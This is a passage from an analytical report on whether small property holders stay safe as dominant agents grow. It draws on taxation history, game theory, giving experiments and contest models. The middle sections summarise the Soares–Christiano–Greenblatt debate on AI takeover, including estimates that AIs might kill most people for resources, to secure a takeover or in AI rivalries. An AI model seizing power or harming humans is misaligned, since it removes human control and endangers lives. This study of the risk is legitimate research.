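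### Retirees and heirs

The usual reply is Hanson's point that retirees produce nothing and still keep their savings. Critics explain this by saying that the young expect to retire themselves, care about their parents, and would find it hard to organise against a group that already has a good deal of power. Only the third reason might apply to AIs, and perhaps not for long if AIs are much better than people at organising. Hanson and Assadi would say that the first applies too, since they expect ems to retire and AIs to become obsolete. Even so, retirees are a poor test of what happens to small holders, because they are numerous, they vote, and together they own a great deal.

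A young heir who has never worked is a better example. He keeps his money even though few workers expect to inherit a fortune and fewer still are fond of him, which rules out two of the three explanations. His shares and houses seem to be protected because they have the same legal form as everybody else's, so a law that took them would have to single him out or else hit millions of other people. His safety therefore depends on how hard it is to write a law that affects only him.

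### Taxing a small owner off his land

A tax can do this without naming the minority, if it falls on something that the minority needs and the majority can easily afford. For example, a majority of AIs might vote for a land tax so high that humans could not afford to keep any land.

Suppose a family earns $20,000 a year from the farm it lives on, and a data-centre company would pay $1m a year to rent the land. If the government taxes land at half its rental value, the family owes $500,000 a year. It cannot pay that by farming, but it can rent out the land and keep the other $500,000, which would make it richer than before. At a rate of 99%, it would keep $10,000 and have no farm. A moderate land tax therefore forces small owners to move without ruining them, but an extreme one amounts to expropriation.

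Relative size matters directly here because the tax bill depends on what the richest bidder would pay for the land. As other people grow richer, the bill rises even if the rate never changes, so a family whose income stays the same will eventually have to leave.

The obvious objection is that the majority owns land too. If there are a thousand such plots and the majority owns 999 of them, the half-rate tax raises $500m, of which the majority pays $499.5m. It gains only if it spends the money on things the last owner does not use, and even then just $500,000, or about $500 a plot. That is little reason to organise a political campaign, and members of the majority might worry that the next tax would fall on them.

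But the majority would also lose very little by taxing land. Most taxes discourage people from producing the taxed good, but a land tax doesn't reduce the amount of land. In Olson's theory, a ruling group grows more reluctant to take property wastefully as its share of income rises, but that reluctance might not stop it from passing a well-designed land tax.

### What became of the landed aristocracy

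Britain's landowners are the usual example of a class that lost its position mostly without violence. When the Industrial Revolution began, a few thousand families owned most of the country's land and dominated Parliament. They also had the most capital, which industry needed. Within about 150 years, industrialists and financiers had far outgrown them.

One explanation is that landlords did not know how much rent a manufacturer could pay. An experienced landlord knew roughly what a farm would yield and could set a rent that left the tenant with little. But only the manufacturer had a good idea of what a mill site was worth to him, so he kept much of the gain. Buying into industry was also difficult. Many manufacturers started with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits, so outsiders had nothing to buy until the fastest growth was over.

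An owner's share can shrink a great deal while he grows richer. If his fortune grows by 8% a year and the economy's total wealth grows by 10%, then after fifty years he is 47 times as rich and his share has fallen by 60%. His h in the taking condition has also risen 47-fold, so he is a more attractive target than when he owned a larger share, unless the costs of taking have risen as much.

How the landowners fared depended heavily on what was on or under their land. From the late 1870s, cheap grain from North America pushed down farm rents, and families who owned little but farmland suffered. Those with coal or city land did much better, and the Grosvenor family, headed by the Duke of Westminster, still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia. In Ireland, where tenants had campaigned against their landlords for decades, the government lent tenants money to buy the estates under a 1903 law and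 paid the landlords a bonus on top of the price. Much of the decline in the landowners' share came from dilution alone, and outright confiscation contributed very little.

The later history of taxation fits the critics' story better. Parliament introduced a new duty on estates at death in 1894, with a top rate of 8%. In 1909, the government proposed several taxes on land, including one of 20% on increases in its value. The House of Lords, where landowners were strong, rejected the budget, then passed it after a general election, and in 1911 lost its power to veto money bills. By 1919, the top rate of estate duty was 40%. Landowners had lost their economic lead, then their veto, and then paid much heavier taxes, in the order the critics would predict. But Parliament repealed the land taxes in 1920, and estate duty also fell on industrialists' fortunes and had reached 40% just after an extremely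 expensive war.

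## The view that a low price lets weak motives decide

Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault leaves open what happens if Arnault wants to give the money away. Even a weak desire would be enough, since he would hardly miss $77. According to the third view of small holdings, sparing the holder requires so little of the dominant agent that almost any preference it has, for or against him, settles what happens, and smallness by itself neither protects nor exposes him.

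This view keeps only two terms from the taking condition, h and V, where V is the most the agent would pay to leave the holder alone. If h is a billionth of the agent's wealth, a V of slightly more than a billionth of that wealth is enough to save the holder. (A concession won by threats is different because it requires no goodwill.) V is negative if the agent would pay to see the holder ruined.

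### One part in a billion

Nate Soares debated this with Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, on the forum LessWrong. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argued that an AI that was truly indifferent to humanity would destroy it. The AI could burn living things for energy, and they would freeze anyway if it enclosed the Sun. People who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival, and Soares thought taking them apart would be easier than guarding against them. To the objection that humans have not killed all the cows, he replied that horses are still around after the arrival of the car because some people like them. He thought making an AI care even slightly about people would be almost as hard as giving it the right goals.

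Christiano replied that Soares should quantify the argument. He guessed that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Most of that gain would come from speed. An AI that industrialised as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. If the AI lost a billionth of everything it could ever reach for each year of delay, it would lose about one part in 12 billion from a month's delay. He considered the energy in the biosphere negligible by comparison.

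Christiano estimated that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, so a billionth is about $100,000. People willingly spend far more than $100 a year on preserving the environment, and even on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He concluded that the real disagreement was over whether an AI would care a tiny amount about humans, which Soares had barely discussed.

In another exchange with Soares, he estimated that humans collectively would devote much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weak creatures. He said that people kill cows because it meaningfully helps them get other things they want, and that they would not do it for arbitrarily insignificant reasons. Whether mild concern for cows is enough to protect them depends on how much people would have to give up. Many people care a little about cows, but cows are still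 killed because most people care more about having beef.

### Caring in shares and caring in amounts

Christiano measures the motive as a share of the agent's resources, but an agent's goodwill may not grow with its wealth. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has defended a version of Christiano's view, and a critic accused him of treating slight caring as if it meant allocating a small percentage of one's resources. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant caring enough to allocate between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources. He agreed that there is another kind of caring that the vast scale of the cosmos would outweigh.

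A reader's comment on Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) describes an AI that cares in the second way. It counts each human death as a loss of one unit and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. It would lose eight billion units by killing eight billion people, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing them. If it could reach 10²⁰ stars, and sparing everyone meant giving up just a trillionth of them, it would kill everyone, because a trillionth would be 100 million stars, more than the eight million it would give up.

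In this example, growth means the AI gives up more by sparing people, because delay means losing a fraction of everything within its reach. An ordinary holding has a fixed value, so growth helps the holder only if V grows too, as it does for the logarithmic agent and for an agent that sets aside a fixed share of its wealth for kindness.

### When sparing is expensive

If sparing people takes so few resources that slight kindness could save them, slight dislike could also be enough to kill them. Christiano said that tiny preferences "one way or the other" would outweigh the incidental gains from grabbing resources. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and thought they were more likely to die for one of three other reasons than because the AI did not care about them at all.

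He considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason. If all of them slowed down by a few days, they would lose almost nothing, but if one slowed down alone, a rival might get a much larger share of the total. Suppose two evenly matched AIs each expect to get half of everything, and protecting people would reduce one AI's expected share to 49%. That AI would be giving up 1% of everything, which is ten million times a billionth.

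Christiano also thought that a fairly weak AI might kill many people during its takeover, because it needed to carry out threats or could not otherwise be sure of its safety. These motives would matter much less for a powerful AI. An AI might also have goals that conflict with human survival, such as turning specifically the Earth into a giant data centre, or it might be too impatient to accept a delay.

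The first two reasons depend on timing. While rivals are still fighting for dominance, a small holding can be worth far more to them than its share of total wealth suggests, because it might affect who wins. Leaving it alone becomes a small sacrifice only after somebody has won securely.

### What counts as being spared

Soares replied that he had not thought much about these scenarios and did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he expected such an AI to build an improved version of whatever it cared about, which he would not count as sparing anyone. People who try to preserve nature might likewise redesign it to prevent wild animals from suffering. He stressed that his post was only about an AI that did not care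 at all.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who largely agreed with Christiano, objected that this gave readers the wrong impression. Most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets distant galaxies. He argued that it would be deceptive to say death was nearly certain if it was not, just as climate activists should not say that missing an emissions target will kill everyone.

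Shulman also argued that even an indifferent AI might spare people for other reasons, such as trade, scientific interest or uncertainty about how other powerful beings would react. When Soares worried about leaving clever enemies alive, Shulman replied that guarding each human with several superintelligent police would take few resources compared with feeding that human. Soares thought it unlikely that humanity would survive confined to the solar system, and said that an AI's reasons to care were a separate subject.

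In their other exchange, Soares and Christiano disagreed about what a slightly kind AI would do. Soares said it might grant people's wishes in ways that ruined them, or change them step by step into something they would never have chosen. Christiano replied that someone who wants to help creatures, and finds that they hate the proposed help, will normally try something else. Soares moved somewhat towards thinking that an AI would keep people alive and warp them rather than kill them.

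Property owners need more than survival. Greenblatt notes that an AI with very little motivation might boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter. He estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and that preserving people only as computer simulations of their brains might take more like a trillionth. An AI willing to use a hundred-billionth might therefore run the simulations but not preserve the Earth. An AI with slight goodwill does whatever satisfies that goodwill with the fewest resources, which may not include leaving anyone's property alone.

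### Estimates since the exchange

In the 2023 discussion, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a one-in-three chance that it would kill everyone. He later lowered the first figure to about 20%. In his 2025 notes, he estimated that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average and would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction.

His argument relies heavily on weak motives. He thinks it perhaps 85% likely that AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because they cared or because somebody else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. He sees about a 20% chance that this motivation would not be enough. Multiplying 85% by the remaining 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough to stop industrial growth from killing most people.

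The commenter who proposed the AI with the stars accepted the general argument but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Using that estimate instead of Greenblatt's 85% would reduce the 70% to about 10%, though neither estimate is based on data.

Greenblatt considers active hostility much less likely than kindness, and puts the chance that it causes many deaths at about 8%. He says an AI might pick up a fixation on humans during training, but would probably come to want something less specific after thinking about it. The same reasoning weakens the case for expecting kindness. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the earlier debate that an agent's idea of kindness might change so much under reflection that it no longer favoured the beings already alive.

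Greenblatt also lists ways a real but slight motive could fail. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay would lose it more than a millionth of what it valued. Competing AIs might be unable to agree to slow down. Or the AI might never get around to it, as people and organisations rarely do a good job of things that take few resources and matter to them only a tiny bit. A slight preference has to be strong enough to justify the effort of acting on it, and that effort may take more resources than the concession itself.

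Soares has kept to his original claim. In a 2025 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, he said that if AIs did not care about people at all and used the world's resources for their own ends, people would tend to die as a side effect.

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, warning of a "meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control of AI very soon (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). That November, he told an audience that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover something like a coin flip (Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*). These are the odds of a takeover, not of people dying after one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as writing that "most people could die" after a permanent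 loss of control, which is consistent with his 2023 estimate.

### Strong agents with limited appetites

A strong agent that already had everything it could use might leave the weak alone even if it didn't care about them. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models a society in which anyone can take anything from a weaker person. In the model, everybody knows who is stronger than whom, force uses up no resources, people cannot form alliances, and each person can consume only a limited amount.

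The paper defines an equilibrium as a division of the goods in which nobody has both the desire and the ability to take something from a weaker person, and nobody wants any of the unclaimed goods. One way to reach it is to let people choose in order of strength, starting with the strongest.

Suppose three people share a harvest of 100 tonnes of grain. The strongest can use 50 tonnes, the second strongest 30 and the weakest 40. The two stronger people take all they can use, which leaves 20 tonnes for the weakest. The table shows how the grain is divided in other harvests, and what the weakest would get if the strongest always wanted more.

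| Harvest (tonnes) | Strongest | Second | Weakest | Weakest, if the strongest has no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 120 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 0 |

If everyone's appetite is limited, the weakest person gets nothing from a harvest of 60 tonnes and as much as he can use from a harvest of 120. At 1,000 tonnes, 880 tonnes go unclaimed. If the strongest has no limit, the weakest gets nothing however large the harvest is. Growth also doesn't help the weakest if appetites grow with it. If the harvest rises from 100 to 120 tonnes but the strongest finds a way to burn 40 more tonnes as fuel, the strongest takes 90, the second takes 30, and the weakest loses the 20 tonnes he had.

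More grain is worth nothing to someone who cannot use it, so h is zero and the strong leave the grain alone even without kindness. But this protects only what the strong do not want, which may not be what the weak originally owned. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider people who can each use only one house. If three such people all like a lake house best, then a hill house, then a cottage in the marsh, the two stronger people take the first two, and the weakest gets the cottage even if he began with the lake house.

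Piccione and Rubinstein defend the limits on consumption by arguing that people cannot physically consume endless amounts. They accept that the desire for wealth has no such limit, because people also want it for influence, ostentation and status, but they leave those motives out. That is a reasonable simplification for a model of consumption, but the omitted motives are the ones most likely to matter to an agent that has become dominant. An agent that wants resources as a means to something else, such as winning a war, may also want more without limit.

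In one case in the model, weak motives would decide the outcome. Piccione points out that the strongest person may have several ways to produce all he wants, and may not pick the one that is best for everyone else. Suppose he can grow his 50 tonnes equally well on the river field or the hillside, but farming by the river would leave everyone else without water. He loses nothing by farming the hillside, so even slight goodwill toward the others would lead him to choose it. Without any goodwill, he might choose either field.

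### What people give when giving is cheap

Christiano's argument uses people as evidence that weak kindness exists. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested how the price of giving affects how much people give. They asked 176 students from economics courses to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous student. A token could be worth more to one student than to the other, which changed what it cost to give. For example, a student might have 40 tokens, each worth ten cents if she kept it and thirty cents if she gave it away, so giving a dollar cost her about 33 cents. Each student made eight such decisions, or eleven in the last session, and the experimenters paid out one at random.

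| Cost of giving the other student $1 | Average share of tokens given |
|---|---|
| $4.00 (last session only) | 8.5% |
| $3.00 | 20% |
| $2.00 | 21% |
| $1.00 | 23% |
| $0.50 | 31% |
| $0.33 | 32% |
| $0.25 (last session only) | 37% |

On average, the students did give away more of their tokens when giving was cheaper. Only 34 students faced the highest and lowest prices, but the trend was the same at the prices in between.

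The averages include a large group that did not respond to price at all. Forty students, or 22.7%, kept every token in every decision, even though each could have given someone thirty cents at a cost of ten. Andreoni and Miller caution that some of these students might have given at prices outside the tested range.

Another twenty-five students always made the two payoffs equal. They passed ten of the 40 tokens when each was worth three times as much to the other student, and thirty when the values were reversed. So they gave up fewer tokens when giving was cheap, although the other student received $3 either way. Eleven students gave the tokens to whoever could get more money for them. Such a person gives nothing when a dollar of giving costs $1.01 and everything when it costs 99 cents, so that small change in price reverses the decision.

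The last session also tested hostility. Andreoni and Miller fixed how many tokens each of two students would get, and let one of them choose what every token was worth, from nothing to ten cents. A student with 10 tokens, paired with someone who had 130, could accept $1 while the other received $13, or reduce the value to six cents, which would cost her 40 cents and the other student $5.20. Seven of the 34 students reduced the value in this case, and eight did so in at least one decision. This supports Christiano's warning that spite can matter as much as kindness when acting on either takes little sacrifice.

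Only one student reduced the value when she had 130 tokens and the other student had 10. People may rarely resent those who have less, which would be good news for small holders. The much higher price may also explain the result, because she had to give up $1.30 to cost the other student ten cents. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

### From students to other agents

The smallest possible gift in the experiment was one token out of 100, or 1%. A student who refused to give up 1% might still give up a billionth, so the forty who kept everything do not refute Christiano.

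They do suggest that a low price relative to total wealth may not be enough. If a student will earn $2m over her life, ten cents is one 20-millionth of that. Forty students would not give up ten cents to hand a stranger thirty. Perhaps they thought only about the money in front of them, or saw no reason to help a fellow student who was not in need. Either way, the cost as a share of their lifetime earnings doesn't predict what they did.

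Giving is also different from refraining from taking. The students were giving away tokens they started with, whereas a dominant agent would be taking property that the small holder already has, and someone who never gives to strangers may still be unwilling to rob them. The setting matters too. Andreoni and Miller mention two "double blind" experiments, designed so that even the experimenters wouldn't know who gave what, in which people gave away only 9.2% and 15% on average. A dominant agent that answers to nobody might behave more like those people than like the students.

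When there are several strong agents, the safety of a small holding depends on whether one generous agent is enough to protect it or all of them must be generous. Suppose there are five agents and, like the students, each has a 77.3% chance of being at least slightly generous. If any one of them can protect the holding by paying for it, the chance that at least one will do so is 99.9%. If any one of them can seize it, and only the generous ones hold back, the chance that it survives is 28%.

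Experiments on students cannot show whether AIs would have such motives. Christiano argues that humans, the only intelligent species we have observed, turned out slightly kind even though evolution was not optimizing for kindness. AIs learn by imitating humans and are under strong pressure to appear kind, so he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that they would have no kindness at all. Soares doubts that humans have the right kind of kindness even now, and thinks an AI's version would probably differ from theirs in important ways. Christiano grants that developers could eventually train kindness out of an AI by giving it enough tasks in which kindness was a serious liability.

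## How much a weak party's resistance is worth

A holder who cannot count on anyone's goodwill may still make a seizure harder by resisting, which raises R in the taking condition. If R falls faster than h as holders get smaller, the smallest are the easiest targets. If R falls more slowly, they are safer than their size suggests. Economists study this with a contest function, a formula that calculates each side's chance of winning, or its share of the prize, from what both sides spend on force.

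### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they have good reason to fight harder. In his model, each of two sides divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and side i receives this share of it:

F_i^m / (F_1^m + F_2^m)

F_1 and F_2 are the two sides' fighting efforts, and m measures how decisive superior force is. (F without a subscript is still the fixed cost of taking.) If one side fights twice as hard as the other, it gets twice the other's share when m is 1 and 32 times the other's share when m is 5.

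Suppose the weaker side starts with a share s of all resources and puts everything into fighting. Let T be the two sides' total fighting effort, also as a share of all resources. Output is then 1 − T, and at m = 1 the weaker side gets s/T of it. The stronger side gets the rest:

(1 − s/T)(1 − T) = 1 + s − T − s/T

The stronger side maximizes this by choosing its effort so that T = √s. The weaker side's share of output is therefore s/√s = √s.

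If the weaker side has 1 of 100 units of resources, its share of what the two sides produce is the square root of 0.01, or 10%. The stronger side uses 9 units to fight and 90 to produce, so the weaker side ends with 9 units, nine times what it started with. The weaker side has no reason to produce anything, because it would get back only a tenth of each unit it added to the pool. The stronger side gets back nine-tenths of what it adds, so it gives up more for each unit it uses to fight.

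At m = 5 there is no such simple formula, but the stronger side does best by putting about 2.796 units into fighting. Its advantage in fighting, raised to the fifth power, is about 171 to 1. The weaker side gets 0.58% of an output of 96.2 units and ends with 0.56 units, a little over half of what it had.

| Decisiveness of force (m) | Stronger side's fighting effort | Weaker side's share of output | What the weaker side ends with |
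|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10% | 9.0 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 3.0% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 1.4% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.58% | 0.56 |

The answer reverses because the effort the stronger side needs to win the last part of the pool depends on m. At m = 1, it would have to increase its effort from 9 units to 19 to raise its share from 90% to 95%. Output would fall from 90 units to 80, and the stronger side would end with 76 units instead of 81, so it lets the weaker side keep its tenth. At m = 5, the stronger side can win almost everything with a few units of effort. With these starting resources, the weaker side breaks even when m is about 3.6.

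If the stronger side grows until the two sides have 10,000 units between them, and the weaker side still has 1, the weaker side ends with 99 units at m = 1 and 1.2 even at m = 5. Its relative stake has fallen a hundredfold, yet it is better off than before, which looks like strong support for the view that small holders gain from their neighbours' growth.

The paradox is about relative standing, though, and both sides can lose by fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, show that two equally productive sides choose the same fighting effort if neither runs out of resources. At m = 1, this applies when the weaker side has more than a quarter of the total. Each side then gets half the output, or a quarter of the original combined resources. A side that starts with 40% of those resources draws level with its rival but ends up with the equivalent of only 25%.

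Garfinkel and Skaperdas also show that being good at production can be a handicap. If two sides have equal resources but one is four times as productive, the less productive side fights twice as hard at m = 1, because it gives up less by fighting, and takes two-thirds of the output. This would help a holder whose labour had become nearly worthless, provided that the dominant agent was not also much better at fighting.

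People in laboratories behave roughly as the model predicts. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, ran 24 experiments with 279 people and found support for the paradox. Subjects mostly pursued their own interests, although those who kept the same partner cooperated somewhat more. But the experimenters set m, the decisiveness of force, so the results cannot show its value outside the laboratory.

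The value of a weak party's resistance is hard to estimate. In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest functions. Economists have since fitted these functions to battles in seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, but battles between armies may be a poor guide to what happens when police evict a landowner.

Szymanski (2006), in *Competitive balance in sports leagues and the paradox of power*, concluded that the paradox disappears once the strong teams are so dominant that they never lose.

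### Defending only what one owns

The weaker side in Hirshleifer's model is as much a raider as a victim. It produces nothing, so all 9 units it ends with come from the stronger side's output, and it benefits when the stronger side grows because there is more to raid. Most of the holders in this report, by contrast, are trying to keep their own property and have no prospect of taking a tenth of everyone else's.

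Suppose the two sides fight only over the holder's property, worth h. If both can afford to spend as much as they like, each side spends a quarter of h on fighting in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's solution at m = 1. For a $10m property, each spends $2.5m and has an even chance of winning, so the taker's expected profit is $2.5m. The taker's wealth, W, does not enter this calculation, so a holder who can afford the $2.5m has the same chance against a neighbour with $100m as against one with $100bn.

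A holder who cannot afford to match the taker does worse. If he spends d on defence, the taker does best to spend √(hd) − d on the attack. The holder keeps √(hd) on average, before subtracting what he spent, and the taker's expected profit is

(√h − √d)²

If the holder has $10m of property but can spend only $100,000 on defence, it keeps $1m on average. The taker spends $900,000 and makes an expected profit of $8.1m. R, the taker's spending plus the property it fails to get, is therefore $1.9m, compared with $7.5m when the holder could spend $2.5m on defence. R falls only to about a quarter when defence spending falls to a twenty-fifth, so a little resistance is worth a good deal more than it costs.

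If the property and the defence both shrink to a tenth, so do R and the taker's profit. This contest function depends on the ratio between the two sides' efforts, so the cost of overcoming a holder falls in proportion to the prize. The holder becomes more vulnerable if his means of defence shrink faster than his property, or if force becomes more decisive. At m = 5, the taker would spend only about $340,000 to overcome the same $100,000 of defence, and would win more than 99% of the property.

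### When wealth is power and seizure is free

In Hirshleifer's model, fighting uses up resources, which gives weak parties some protection. *Pillage and Property* (Jordan, 2006) removes that protection. In its pillage games, any group can take property from any weaker group without using up resources or risking failure. In one version, a group's power is its members' total wealth, so every seizure also changes who can take from whom.

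Agents who neither gain nor lose from a seizure stay out of it. The seizure succeeds if those who gain are together richer than those who lose. Jordan calls a set of divisions of wealth stable if no seizure can turn one division in the set into another in the set, and every division outside the set can be turned into one inside it by a seizure.

*Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (Rowat and Kerber, 2014) lists the stable divisions of wealth among three agents when power equals wealth. One agent may own everything, two may own half each, or one may own half while the other two own a quarter each.

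Suppose Anna owns half, and Ben and Carl own a quarter each. Anna is richer than Ben and could rob him if Carl stayed out. But she would then own three-quarters and could rob Carl too. If Carl sees this coming, he sides with Ben, and together they are exactly as rich as Anna, which is enough to stop her. If Anna started with 60% and the others with 20% each, their alliance would be too weak and she could take everything at once.

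Much smaller holdings can also be part of such a balance. Suppose five agents own 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16 of the wealth. In a move to another division made up only of such fractions, everyone who gains must at least double his holding. The gainers therefore together gain at least as much as they now own. The losers cannot lose more than they own, so the gainers cannot be richer than the losers, and the move fails. An agent with a sixteenth of the wealth is safe here because of how the other fifteen-sixteenths are divided.

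Once one agent owns more than half, no alliance of the others can stop it, so it makes no difference to a minority holder whether that agent has 51% or 99.9%. The dominant agent's growth endangers the holder when it takes the agent past the halfway point. Growth beyond that adds no further danger, but only because the holder already has no way to stop the agent.

The halfway point depends on how wealth turns into power. Rowat and Kerber also consider a version where each agent's power is the square root of its wealth. One stable division then gives one agent two-thirds of the wealth and the other two a sixth each. Under the same rule, ten allies with 1% each would be stronger than a single agent with 90%.

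However, having an equal vote does not protect everyone. If larger groups always beat smaller ones and wealth only breaks ties, every stable division among three agents gives two of them half each and leaves nothing for the third, whom the other two can outvote.

### Paying a subordinate to stay

A strong party may prefer to give a weak one a share rather than fight it. Biologists have studied this in animals that breed in groups, where a dominant individual sometimes lets a subordinate have some of the group's offspring. They call the inequality in breeding reproductive skew. According to *Problems of distinguishing among models of reproductive skew*, Sandra Vehrencamp first presented a model of it in 1978 and developed the theory in 1983. In 1993, Hudson Reeve and Francis Ratnieks distinguished between a staying incentive, the share of breeding that stops a subordinate from leaving, and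 a peace incentive, the share that stops it from fighting to the death for control of the group.

Let the dominant's output of offspring be 1 if it breeds alone, and let g be the pair's combined output. The subordinate would produce x if it left, and has a chance f of winning a fight. Relatedness, r, matters because an animal also spreads its genes through its relatives' offspring. It is 0 for strangers and ½ for full siblings in most species.

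If the subordinate stays and gets a share p, its payoff is pg from its own offspring plus r(1 − p)g from the dominant's. If it leaves, it gets x + r. It therefore stays if

p ≥ [x − r(g − 1)] / [g(1 − r)]

If it fights, the winner breeds alone, so the subordinate's expected payoff is f + r(1 − f). It keeps the peace if

p ≥ [f(1 − r) − r(g − 1)] / [g(1 − r)]

The dominant party has to give the larger of the two shares, or nothing if both are negative. In the table, the two parties together produce twice what the dominant party would alone.

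| Subordinate | Output if it leaves (x) | Chance of winning a fight (f) | Share needed to make it stay | Share needed to prevent a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger with good prospects elsewhere | 0.6 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Stranger with poor prospects elsewhere | 0.1 | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Weak stranger with poor prospects elsewhere | 0.1 | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| Sibling with good prospects elsewhere | 0.6 | 20% | 10% | None |

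The concession shrinks as the subordinate's alternatives get worse, but it does not grow with the dominant's success. If the pair's output rose tenfold while the first stranger's prospects elsewhere stayed the same, the share needed to keep the stranger would fall from 30% to 3%, which would still give it 0.6 offspring. A subordinate in this position is no worse off with a smaller share of a larger total, but it does not benefit from the growth.

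A subordinate that contributes nothing is in a worse position. If g is 1 and the two are strangers, the dominant keeps 1 − f if it gives up a share to keep the peace and gets 1 − f on average if it fights, so it has no reason to concede unless the fight itself would do damage. A government might also refuse a concession it could bear, to discourage others from asking.

Clutton-Brock (1998) lists the conditions this theory needs. Subordinates must be useful to the dominant and less likely to leave or fight if they are allowed to breed, and the dominant must be able to control their breeding without any loss to itself. The last condition is hard to meet. In rival "tug-of-war" models, the dominant has only partial control and the subordinate gets whatever it can win in a struggle, much as in Hirshleifer's model.

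Some field evidence fits the concession theory. Andrade, Miranda and colleagues (2016), in *Reproductive concessions between related and unrelated members promote eusociality in bees*, found that dominant females of the orchid bee *Euglossa melanotricha* control breeding but let both related and unrelated subordinates produce some of the offspring.

Cichlid subordinates also reproduce less in species whose group members are more closely related, as expected, according to figures collected in *Age‐ and sex‐dependent variation in relatedness corresponds to reproductive skew*. In *J. ornatus*, where group members are not closely related, helpers are the parents of 41–56% of the young. In *N. pulcher*, where relatedness is mixed, subordinates' share is 2.5–19%. In *N. obscurus*, where relatedness is particularly high, subordinates have underdeveloped gonads. However, these species may differ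 in other ways, including how hard it is for a fish to survive alone.

The theory has a mixed record in tests between groups of one population, but it fits almost every species tested in comparisons between populations, according to *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge*, which uses research on skew as a test case. Even the better result may be only weak support for the theory, because the more general theory of kin selection explains the same pattern more simply.

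Some dominants may also allow a subordinate more breeding than its alternatives require, even when they could restrict it. *A biological employment model of reproductive inequality* deals with such cases, which are mistakes under the simplest concession model. Similar behavior in people would help a minority holder, because the strong would not always push the weak down to the least they will accept. The evidence from animals therefore supports the general idea that better alternatives help a subordinate, but not the exact values in the table.

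### Fixed costs, outsiders and cheap force

None of these models includes the fixed cost F, and adding it makes resistance more valuable. Suppose every seizure costs $1m before any fighting starts. If nobody resists, the agent takes any holding worth more than $1m. At m = 1, a holder who can afford the best defence cuts the agent's expected profit to a quarter of h, so the agent takes only holdings worth more than $4m. If holders can spend only 1% of what they own on defence, the threshold is about $1.23m.

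The two-sided models also leave out third parties who might intervene. The holder with $10m of property and $100,000 for defence can expect to keep $1m. If an ally adds $1.5m to the defence, the holder can expect to keep $4m, enough to repay the ally and still be better off. This works only if the holder can credibly promise repayment and the ally would not rather join the attack.

Outsiders can also help the stronger side, as when a distant government sends its army to a frontier where settlers and the people they are displacing had been more evenly matched. *The paradox of power revisited* (Cruz and Torrens, 2019) models a group whose members fight over resources while the group is in conflict with outsiders. In the model, the paradox of power holds for the fight inside the group but not for the conflict with outsiders.

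Without intervention, a balance among many agents may not last. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2025) finds that power and resources in large societies inevitably end up with a few. Two closely matched leaders can outgrow a weaker third party just by competing with each other. In Jordan's model, the balance lasts partly because agents can gain power only by taking someone else's wealth.

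Cheap automated force could matter more than any of this. The calculations so far assume that both sides pay the same price for force. Suppose instead that the taker's machines provide a hundred times as much force per dollar as the holder's guards, and that each side spends the amount that is best for it. At m = 1, the holder's expected share of his $10m property falls from a half to 1/101, or about $99,000. Each side spends about $98,000, and the taker's expected profit rises from $2.5m to $9.8m.

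If holders can buy the same machines at the same price, the ratio formula again gives them an even chance. The result is less reassuring if success depends instead on the difference between the two sides' forces, because a small prize may then not be worth arming for. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) analyses this kind of contest, in which the outcome may be peace, submission, insurgency or war.

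Suppose that, when two sides are evenly matched, each extra weapon raises a side's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points. If a weapon costs $1m, neither side will buy one to fight over a prize worth less than $40m. If the price falls to $10,000 for everyone, that threshold drops to $400,000, and holdings worth between $400,000 and $40m, which were safe only because weapons were expensive, become worth fighting over.

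## Small claims that cost more to defend or collect than they are worth

A lawyer who contests a seizure has to read the file, write to the other side and appear in court, whether the property is worth $2,000 or $2m. The taker also has fixed costs, F in the taking condition. Suppose that contesting the seizure of a holding worth h costs the owner L and has a chance p of saving it. Contesting is worthwhile only if ph is more than L, while an unopposed seizure is worthwhile if h is more than F. A holding worth between F and L/p is therefore worth taking but not worth defending.

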